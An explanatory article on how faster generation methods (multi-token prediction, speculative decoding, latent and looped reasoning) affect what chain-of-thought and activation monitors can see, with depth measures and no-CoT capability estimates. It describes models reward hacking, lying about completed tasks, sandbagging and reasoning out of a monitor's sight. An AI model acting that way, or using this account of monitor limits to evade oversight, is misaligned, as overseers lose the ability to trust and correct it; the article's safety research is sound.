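# Multi-token prediction, speculative decoding and what monitors can observe

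## What can a monitor see while a language model works?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, which are small pieces such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. It usually produces one token at a time, and each requires a run through the entire network, so long outputs are slow and expensive. Engineers have found several ways to reduce the time and expense. They train models to predict several tokens at once (multi-token prediction), let a faster component draft tokens for the full model to check (speculative decoding), stop a run partway through the network, or have the model work in vectors instead of words.

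These techniques also matter for safety. Companies now run language models as agents that browse the internet, write code and act for long stretches without a person watching. Much of the oversight of these agents consists of reading what they write, including the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a modern reasoning model writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or a second language model, can search the CoT for signs of trouble. If a faster way of generating text shifts computation out of the CoT, the monitor has less information to work with.

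### One token, from input to output

When a user types a question, the software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the vectors the layers compute are the model's activations, or hidden states.

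To get the next token, the software needs only the top-layer vector at the last position. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) gives the standard step in two formulas:

hₜ = F(E(x₁), …, E(xₜ))

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Softmax(W hₜ)

Here E looks up the vector for a token, F is the stack of layers, and hₜ is the top-layer vector at position t. The matrix W turns hₜ into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from this distribution (sampling), appends it to the text and feeds it back in as the input at position t+1. Repeating these steps is called autoregressive generation.

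Recomputing the whole text for every new token would be wasteful, and attention allows a shortcut. At each layer a position has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares the query of the newest position with the keys of all positions so far, and the comparison sets how much of each value flows in:

oₜ = softmax(qₜ Kᵀ / √d) V

where K and V hold the keys and values and d is the length of a key. Since attention looks only backwards, a new token leaves the earlier keys and values as they were. The software therefore stores them, in what engineers call the KV cache, and computes only the new position. For Llama-3-70B the cache grows by 327,680 bytes with every token, according to Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

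### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Two things, then, carry information from one position to the next: the sampled token and the cache.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of size |V| conveys at most log₂|V| bits, which *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts at about 15. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much. The usable information in a hidden state is surely smaller than its storage size. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) allows for this by counting only the effective bits per dimension, and still concludes that the vector can hold far more than the token. The token does not carry the rest of the top-layer vector's contents, such as runner-up answers or a half-finished calculation, back to the bottom of the network.

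Although the cache is wide, a model cannot do all its reasoning there, because cached information cannot move down through the layers. The keys and values of layer 30 are computed from the activations that enter layer 30, and only layer 30 reads them at later positions. Information in the cache can move forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, so the output of layer 80 at one position can reach layer 1 at the next only as a token.

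Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for reading the CoT on the fact that when a problem requires a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, the chain must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Each step takes up at least some of the network's depth, which is fixed. In an 80-layer model, any path from input to output crosses 80 layers, however long the prompt; a longer prompt adds parallel work but no depth. A model that feeds its own tokens back starts again from layer 1 each time, so 1,000 tokens of CoT allow a chain of up to 80,000 layer steps. The longest chain that can avoid the text is the model's opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report for their near-frontier models.

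So far the argument concerns only architecture, and for a standard transformer it is hard to dispute. The safety conclusion also requires that people can understand what passes through the text, and a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues reply that pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use language the way people do. This is an observation about current models, and they say heavy reinforcement learning is one thing that might weaken the tendency, because it rewards results and not legibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, accepts the argument and recommends that, other things equal, developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning until interpretability tools offer comparable insight.

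The more reasoning a model can do in one forward pass, the less the argument protects, and models can do a fair amount. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects experiments in which hidden states encode whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, and others in which a model recalls and uses the linking fact in a two-step question before it writes out the steps. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from propensity. A model must write down its reasoning on hard tasks but may only tend to on easier ones, and it could lose that tendency through training or override it if it becomes aware of the monitor. They leave open whether all of the most serious harms require hard reasoning.

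A CoT can also be incomplete or misleading about how the model reached its answer, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. An unfaithful CoT can still be useful for monitoring, because a monitor looks for something specific, such as an intention to cheat on a test, which may appear in the text even if most of the computation does not. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write phrases like "Let's hack" in their CoT. The activations of a single layer are also only a partial record of the computation.

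### Text, actions and activations

An action monitor reads an agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. A CoT monitor reads the written reasoning, often together with the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared these approaches using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Monitors that read only actions did poorly, those that read only the CoT did much better, and those that read everything did best. Longer CoTs generally made detection easier.

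An activation monitor reads a model's hidden states instead of its text. It usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. The simplest probe is a direction in activation space, found by averaging the hidden states over examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. The monitor then measures how far a new hidden state points along that direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used this method to find a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a shortcut its designers did not intend. The company's probes caught cases that CoT monitors missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result, but probes are already in everyday use elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered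 system for the company's internal traffic, which starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally people.

Probes add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But a researcher fits each probe to the vectors of a particular layer in a particular model. If the relevant computation moves to another component, the probe still reads the original layer, which is an important limitation for new architectures.

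### How researchers score a monitor

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions accurately. This depends on both the agent and the monitor, so even a perfectly honest CoT in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that cannot read French. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the word more broadly, to mean how well people can tell from all the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

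Researchers score a monitor on runs they already know to be misbehaving or innocent. The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent runs that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR. Guan and colleagues multiply TPR by TNR. A monitor that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

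They prefer this product to F1, a common measure that combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), because F1 changes with how often the agent misbehaves. For a monitor with TPR and TNR both at 0.99, F1 is 0.99 if half of all runs are bad. If one run in a hundred is bad, false alarms are as numerous as correct ones and F1 drops to about 0.66. The product is 0.98 in both cases. Models misbehave at different rates, so comparing them requires a measure that doesn't depend on that rate.

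Many monitors, especially probes, output a score, and an operator chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more innocent ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises this trade-off. The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless, because the area includes thresholds that produce too many false alarms for any operator to handle. At an FPR of 1 percent, a company that screens a million innocent runs a day gets ten thousand false alarms a day. Researchers therefore often fix a tolerable FPR and report the TPR at that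 rate.

The main weakness of all these scores is that their labels can be wrong. In one test, Guan and colleagues set coding tasks that no honest solution should pass and treat any pass as cheating, so the label is wrong if a task can be solved honestly. Another test gives the agent broken tools and checks whether it lies about having finished. In this test they found some misbehaviour that left no trace in the CoT, which fits the argument from necessity, since such a lie takes hardly any reasoning. They judged the models of the time fairly monitorable overall, but the later *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

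### Why generation is slow

The pressure to change how models generate text comes from hardware. For each new token the chip must fetch every weight from memory, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and move on. In the usual 16-bit format a weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does one arithmetic operation per byte fetched. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, by Singh's calculation. For Llama-3-70B the weights come to 140 gigabytes. At the speeds of one H100, reading them takes about 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.14. (The model does not fit on one such chip, but dividing it among several shortens both times alike.)

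Serving many users together helps because one reading of the weights serves all of them. It does not help with the cache, which is separate for each user and reaches 42 gigabytes for a single Llama-3-70B text of 128,000 tokens. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the long thinking reasoning models do before answering adds greatly to the delay and strains memory. The text most useful for monitoring is therefore also a large part of what companies would like to shorten or speed up.

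Reading a prompt has no such problem. All its tokens are known in advance, so the model processes them in parallel and each weight serves many positions at once. For the same reason a pass over five known tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one. The difficulty in generation is that the next five tokens are not yet known, and the techniques get around it in different ways:

- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position instead of only the next.
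- Speculative decoding lets a cheap drafter propose several tokens, which the full model, the target, then checks in one pass.
- Some models commit several tokens to the output in one pass, among them diffusion models, which produce a whole stretch of text at once and refine it over repeated passes.
- Early exit takes a token from an intermediate layer and skips the layers above.
- Latent reasoning feeds a hidden state back as the next input in place of a token, and returns to words only for the answer.
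- A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token, which adds depth without adding weights.

### Three questions for every technique

Some speed-ups are lossless, meaning they leave the probability of every possible output unchanged. A monitor that reads only the output then works as well as before, even if the model's internal computation is different. Other speed-ups change the probabilities, which may make the text easier or harder to monitor, and the only way to find out which is to measure it.

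A model may be able to do more reasoning without writing it in its chain of thought, whether or not it currently does so. For example, a looped transformer may keep writing ordinary English even after the number of steps it can take between one word and the next has doubled. The text looks the same to a reader, but the argument that hard reasoning must appear in it is weaker.

*Do existing tools still cover the components that do the computation?* A lossless speed-up can add a second network that no probe covers, even though the text is unaffected and the target model reasons no deeper than before. A model that reasons in vectors writes less for a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor to read, but those vectors are activations, so a researcher with access to the model can train a probe on them.

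## How can unwritten reasoning be measured?

A chain of thought does not directly show how much more a model could have worked out without writing it down. Researchers estimate this in two ways. They calculate from the architecture the longest chain of operations that can run between one readable token and the next, or they make the model answer immediately and test how hard a problem it can still solve.

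### Depth as a property of the architecture

Counting layers, as with the 80-layer model above, is a rough way to do the calculation because "layer" has no settled definition. A normalisation step might or might not count as one, and an attention layer contains more operations in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore replaces layers with circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory.

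A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, wired from inputs to outputs without loops. In their version a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path. Operations that can run side by side add nothing to it, so depth corresponds to the time the calculation would take with unlimited processors. The depth of a neural network f is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

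Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

The size of the circuits must also be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

To measure opaque serial depth, one marks some points in the computation as readable, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch of unreadable computation between a readable point and the earlier readable points it depends on. In a standard transformer, every sampled token is readable, so that stretch is a single forward pass.

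Complexity theory gives a reason to care about this number. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve easily with enough sequential steps. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. If the conjecture holds, a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one pass. But the theory describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so we cannot use it to determine which plans a particular model can compute in one pass.

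Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, and the network's own code is such a circuit. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at a readable point and works back through the operations that produced it. It adds up their depths, keeps the deepest branch wherever several meet, and stops when it reaches other readable points. Long sums account for most of the total depth. A gate takes only two inputs, so the circuit adds numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs until one remains, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds for n numbers, or 12 rounds for four thousand.

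They worked out bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, and wrote a calculator that does the same from a model's code in a few seconds:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length also has little effect. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens adds eight steps. The calculator's results are about 28 percent too high because it doesn't account for shortcuts that a person would spot.

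Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel feedforward blocks. The model had 11 billion active parameters and a bound of 4,096, far below that of the similar-sized Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but their test model also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and this difference alone accounts for more than half of the gap.

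### What counts as readable

All of this depends on which points we count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people, or in practice models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the contents of a point. The second is to ask what training optimised those contents for. They think the CoTs of current reasoning models still pass the second test because the models were pretrained on human writing, a reason Korbak and colleagues also relied on.

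Both tests need judgement, and question-answering needs a finished model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that a company could apply before it trains anything. Their version, from Redwood Research, is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It treats tokens as readable on three conditions:

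- The model learned to produce them in pretraining on material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as text.
- The model can output nothing else at that point. Hidden states fail this condition, and so do newly invented symbols with no human meaning.
- The developers have not altered the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, for example by training it to pack its activations into words.

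They also state a rule that follows from these: training must not send gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, from later computation back through the token. Ordinary sampling already blocks these gradients.

A company can check every condition from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Prompting, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reinforcement learning don't change the result, even when they make the CoT illegible, so a model whose CoT is gibberish can have the same NLS depth as one that writes clear English. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a company learns whether the CoT stayed legible only after it has trained the model. They considered also requiring that a model perform equally well when someone paraphrases its reasoning, which would show that it relies on what the words mean to people,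 but left this out for the same reason.

The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Some experimental models pass on a weighted mixture of likely tokens at each reasoning step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable, because it is made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque, because pretraining did not include blends of word vectors. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the two measurements differ by a factor of about 1,000.

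### A worked count

For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in a hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. The gates are a little more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because each may compute any function of two 32-bit values. A circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates.

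Take a made-up model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens. The rule assumes that attention compares queries and keys of about 128 numbers each and that the feedforward step widens the vector fourfold, here to 16,384. One layer then costs roughly the following:

| Operation | Numbers to add up | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 12 |
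| Compare a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Combine values from all positions | 32,768 | 15 |
| Project the result back | 4,096 | 12 |
| Feedforward step, widening | 4,096 | 12 |
| Feedforward step, narrowing | 16,384 | 14 |
| Scaling, non-linear functions and the like | – | 8 |
| Total | | 80 |

A 32-layer model performs 2,560 dependent steps between one committed token and the next. The KV cache does not lengthen this path, because nothing in it moves back down the layers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the whole chain may be 2.56 million steps long, but a reader can see a new token every 2,560 steps.

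Now suppose that at one position the model feeds its top-layer vector into the next pass instead of a token. Nobody can read that vector, so the distance between readable tokens doubles to 5,120 steps. With k vectors in a row, the distance is (k + 1) × 2,560 steps, or 28,160 for ten vectors and about 2.56 million for a thousand. Passing on a thousand vectors takes about as much computation as writing 1,000 tokens, but leaves the reader no tokens to read along the way.

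For a real model, Sheffield and colleagues work through Gemma 3 1B in detail. In 22 of its layers attention looks back only 512 tokens, and each of these costs 73 steps. The 4 layers that see the whole text cost 79 each, and choosing the output token takes another 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 for the same model. Much of the difference arises because gates in the newer definition can multiply by a weight and add in one step, or handle two 16-bit numbers at once. Sheffield and colleagues also run normalisation in parallel with other work. The calculator gives 5,728, so this small model now has three published bounds, the largest almost three times the smallest. All three are correct, but outsiders would learn very little if a company announced a depth of 5,000 for a secret model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting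 depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculated by the same method. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish what evidence would convince them that an architecture with room for much more latent reasoning does not reduce monitorability.

### Depth compared with layer count

Across open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers, so for an ordinary transformer a layer count would work nearly as well. NLS depth also grows slowly, roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, and no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect NLS depth to double only every three to four years. A switch to passing on vectors would increase it so much more that even a measure off by a factor of three would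 detect the change.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. One outlier, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, runs two long normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers. Each routine adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But each takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

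They take the other case, Kimi-K3, more seriously. This model replaces part of its attention with a running summary that it updates at every token. Updating the summary one token at a time would add depth with every token, but an equivalent calculation does the updates largely in parallel, and depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, whichever method the software uses. The depth therefore increases moderately, which they consider somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers. Looped models fall in between, with a depth that rises in proportion to the number of loops. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines many tokens at once, has a high NLS depth because it carries vectors from one round to the next alongside the text.

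### The no-CoT time horizon

A behavioural measure avoids questions about gates and nodes. It adapts a method from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success against task length and find where it crosses 50 percent.

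METR lets models write as much as they like, whereas *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied METR's method to models that had to answer without a CoT. The tasks include competition mathematics, chess puzzles, chains of look-ups and detecting sabotage in another agent's work, and most require only a single-token answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

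The method barely worked for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), members of the same team told the model to give its final answer as the first token and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where the curve crosses 50 percent. The fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours on which they assumed Astra would score zero, and the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Other assumptions about the imaginary tasks gave medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

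The headline number depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran. The assumption about them is reasonable enough, given that Astra solved only 31 percent of the sudokus and 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles (a number puzzle similar to sudoku) in the real suite. But the raw scores are better evidence of a change between GPT-5.5 and Astra. Accuracy without a CoT rose from 28 to 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 63 to 100 percent on chained look-ups and from 39 to 77 percent on competition mathematics. Some of the gain may come from Astra's different system prompt, which helped it to answer without reasoning, although the team doubts that this matters much.

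The 80 percent horizon is steadier, at 60 seconds on the real short-answer tasks and 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones added. The tasks Astra can do reliably without written reasoning are therefore much shorter than the headline figure.

Separate tests support this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the British institute's own testing of models before their release. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in these tests Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. These times, too, are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

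A 20-minute horizon refers to how long people take to do the tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model deliberates in secret for 20 minutes. Human time also doesn't track difficulty for a network closely, since some tasks that are slow for people take a network only a single pass and some quick ones are hard for it. Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions, so a different mix of tasks would give a different average.

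### Does depth predict what models can do silently?

Gould and colleagues also fitted the no-CoT horizon against model size for 35 open-weight models. They report that doubling the horizon takes 4.2 times as many total parameters, or 1.3 times as many layers. The layer figure has attracted attention because it seems to mean that a small increase in depth allows much more silent reasoning.

It probably does not mean that. Larger models usually have more layers, but they are also wider and often newer and better trained. At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues found for NLS depth, a model with 4.2 times the parameters would typically be about 1.45 times as deep. This is close enough to 1.3 to suggest that both figures describe a single trend, in which models get bigger in every way at once, though the match can only be rough because Sheffield and colleagues count active parameters.

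Eight doublings would extend a horizon of 3 minutes to almost 13 hours. The layer figure implies that this takes a model about 8 times as deep, which sounds feasible, while the parameter figure implies one about 97,000 times as large, which does not. If both figures come from the same trend, they describe the same model, so a developer who only added layers would have no reason to expect the whole gain. Isolating the effect of depth would require training models that differ in depth and little else.

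No-CoT reasoning depends on training as well as size. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that it improves as a base model gets better at predicting text (measured by lower perplexity), and that some architectural changes improve it too. Gould and colleagues used models released up to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra seems to have passed 7 minutes within months.

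Depth also doesn't measure parallel work, which can matter a lot. In one experiment, the Astra team added a string of counting numbers to the end of each prompt as filler tokens. The numbers contain nothing about the problem and, like any lengthening of the prompt, add parallel work but almost no depth. With 500 of them, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. But on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

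For a similar reason, NLS depth can be much the same for deeply recurrent models that talk to each other in English and for a group that exchanges activations, even though the second arrangement allows far more computation without any readable text in between. This difference worries Sheffield and colleagues, who suggest also tracking the largest amount of arithmetic that any group of models can do without passing through readable tokens.

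The behavioural test needs a finished model, and there is no standard way to bring out everything the model can do. Testers who make too little effort may miss an ability or fail to notice that the model is underperforming on purpose, but heavy fine-tuning on the test tasks may teach the model something it could not do before.

Depth is an upper limit on how much computation a model could do in sequence, and even an exact figure for it doesn't measure how much of that capacity the model uses. Some researchers have trained models to do several steps of a written CoT in one forward pass. This training doesn't change the architecture, so NLS depth stays the same even though the model now does silently what it used to write down.

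## Does training on several future tokens make a model plan more without writing it down?

Multi-token prediction (MTP) is another change in training that need not alter how much computation a model can do between one written token and the next. Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens encourages it to prepare further ahead in its activations, which may leave less to work out in its CoT. On some small puzzles that require planning, models trained with MTP solve far more without writing out any steps. In models trained on ordinary text, the differences found so far are small, and nobody seems to have tested whether those models write down less of their reasoning.

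### The loss and the extra heads

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For next-token prediction the loss is

L_NTP = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

which adds up a penalty over every position t in the text. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty. MTP adds K prediction heads, small components that each predict a token further on, and gives each head a loss of its own:

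L_MTP = L_NTP + (λ/K) · (L₁ + … + L_K)

Lₖ = −Σₜ log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

λ sets how much the extra predictions count. Suppose the text contains "The capital of France is Paris". At "France", the next-token loss depends only on how well the model predicts "is", which takes little more than grammar. With one extra head, the loss at that position also depends on how well the model predicts "Paris", so the loss is lower if the model's layers retrieve the capital a token early.

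Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* that training on several future tokens can help large models. In their design, the text passes through a shared stack of layers, the trunk. Each predicted token has its own head, which is one more transformer layer on top of the trunk, and all the heads use the same output matrix to turn their vectors into probabilities. The heads work in parallel, so the head for the token after next does not receive the next token as input.

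"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" reports on models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters trained on computer code. Multi-token prediction (MTP) made the small models worse and the large ones better. At 13 billion parameters, the MTP model solved 12 percent more problems on HumanEval and 17 percent more on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, than a comparable model trained to predict one token at a time. At 7 billion, predicting four tokens raised the share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0 to 33.8 percent, but predicting eight raised it to only 30.7.

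Multi-token training helped much less with ordinary language. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens matched the next-token baseline, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models answered after writing a chain of thought, the two-token model scored higher than the baseline after 200 billion tokens of training but lower after 500 billion.

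The Chinese company DeepSeek arranged the extra predictions in sequence for its model DeepSeek-V3. Each extra module has its own transformer block and projection layer but shares the embedding table and output head, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, the module for the token after next takes in the trunk's vector and the embedding of the actual next token. Each later module takes in the vector from the module before it and one more actual token. Every prediction therefore depends on all the tokens before it, unlike predictions from parallel heads.

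This difference probably matters for planning. A parallel head uses only the trunk's activations, whereas a sequential module receives part of the missing information directly, so it is likely to put less pressure on the trunk to look ahead.

DeepSeek-V3 predicts the next token and one extra. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that when the extra token was used as a draft for faster generation, the model accepted it 85 to 90 percent of the time and produced 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Other developers of open models soon adopted the sequential design. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, and Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, adds DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3. But DeepSeek dropped multi-token prediction for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and instead trained a separate drafter after pretraining.

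### What the extra heads teach the trunk

Teoh set out to improve MTP, and the analysis also helps to explain what the trunk learns from it. Take one extra head and one later token. Let p be the head's early prediction for that token, as a list of probabilities. Let q be the model's own next-token prediction for it, made once the model has read everything that comes before. Let x stand for the token in the training text, with 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The gradient that reaches the head's hidden state then splits into two parts:

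Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x)

where W is the output matrix. The part with p − q pulls the early prediction towards the model's own later one, which researchers call self-distillation. Teoh calls the part with q − x the residual.

For example, suppose the head gives "red" and "blue" 50 percent each, the model later gives "red" 90 percent, and the text happens to contain "blue". Self-distillation pushes the head towards "red" with a strength of 0.4. The residual pushes it towards "blue" with a strength of 0.9, so the head moves towards "blue" by the difference, 0.5. But the model was probably right to favour "red", even though the text contained the less likely word.

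Such accidents do not average out within a single training step. In Teoh's experiments, the residual made up about 80 percent of the MTP gradient that reached the trunk, although its signal-to-noise ratio was only about a quarter of the self-distillation part's. The ratio between the two rose from 4.1 in the smallest model to 4.6 in the largest. A small step along the residual made next-token prediction worse, while a step along the self-distillation part improved it.

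Soft-MTP, Teoh's remedy, removes the residual from what the heads and trunk receive. It adds to the next-token hidden state a term whose value is zero but whose gradient exactly cancels the residual at the extra head. This takes one line of code and adds no measurable cost. Teoh trained models of four sizes on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three extra heads in DeepSeek's arrangement. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over eight standard tests:

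| Parameters | Perplexity, next-token | Perplexity, MTP | Perplexity, Soft-MTP | Accuracy, next-token | Accuracy, MTP | Accuracy, Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167M | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.42% | 46.84% | 46.91% |
| 332M | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.79% | 50.38% | 50.46% |
| 689M | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.79% | 54.47% | 55.01% |
| 1.2B | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.75% | 56.80% | 57.31% |

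At every size, standard MTP made the model worse at predicting the next token of this kind of text. Soft-MTP partly reversed this. Pachocki and colleagues found that models' ability without a chain of thought improves as perplexity falls, so their finding gives no reason to expect MTP to increase silent reasoning at these sizes.

The accuracy columns also give a crude measure of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because these tests don't allow a CoT. At 1.2 billion parameters, standard MTP changed the average by 0.05 points, while Soft-MTP raised it by 0.56. However, the questions are fairly easy, and few require a long chain of steps.

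Soft-MTP also matters for monitoring because the gradient it keeps trains the trunk to hold, at each position, information about what the model itself will predict a few tokens later. Teoh did not test whether this produces more planning. If developers adopt Soft-MTP, results for standard MTP may not carry over.

### What is left after the heads are gone

After training, a developer can discard the extra heads or keep them as drafters for speculative decoding. If they are discarded, the trunk and the next-token head generate text in the ordinary way, one token per forward pass. Removing the extra heads doesn't change any next-token probability, because nothing they compute flows back into the trunk or its KV cache. A monitor with access to the output still has every token that the model's later computation depends on.

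Opaque serial depth also stays the same, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only operations that lead to an output token, and a discarded head's operations don't lead to one.

In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the depth even fell a little. They kept the number of parameters equal by removing one layer from the trunk for every layer they added as an extra head. If the baseline has 32 layers, its four-token counterpart has 29 between the input and the next token. At the 80 dependent steps per layer calculated earlier for a hypothetical model, that is 2,320 steps instead of 2,560. The larger multi-token models still wrote better code than their baselines, so they must have used the remaining layers more effectively.

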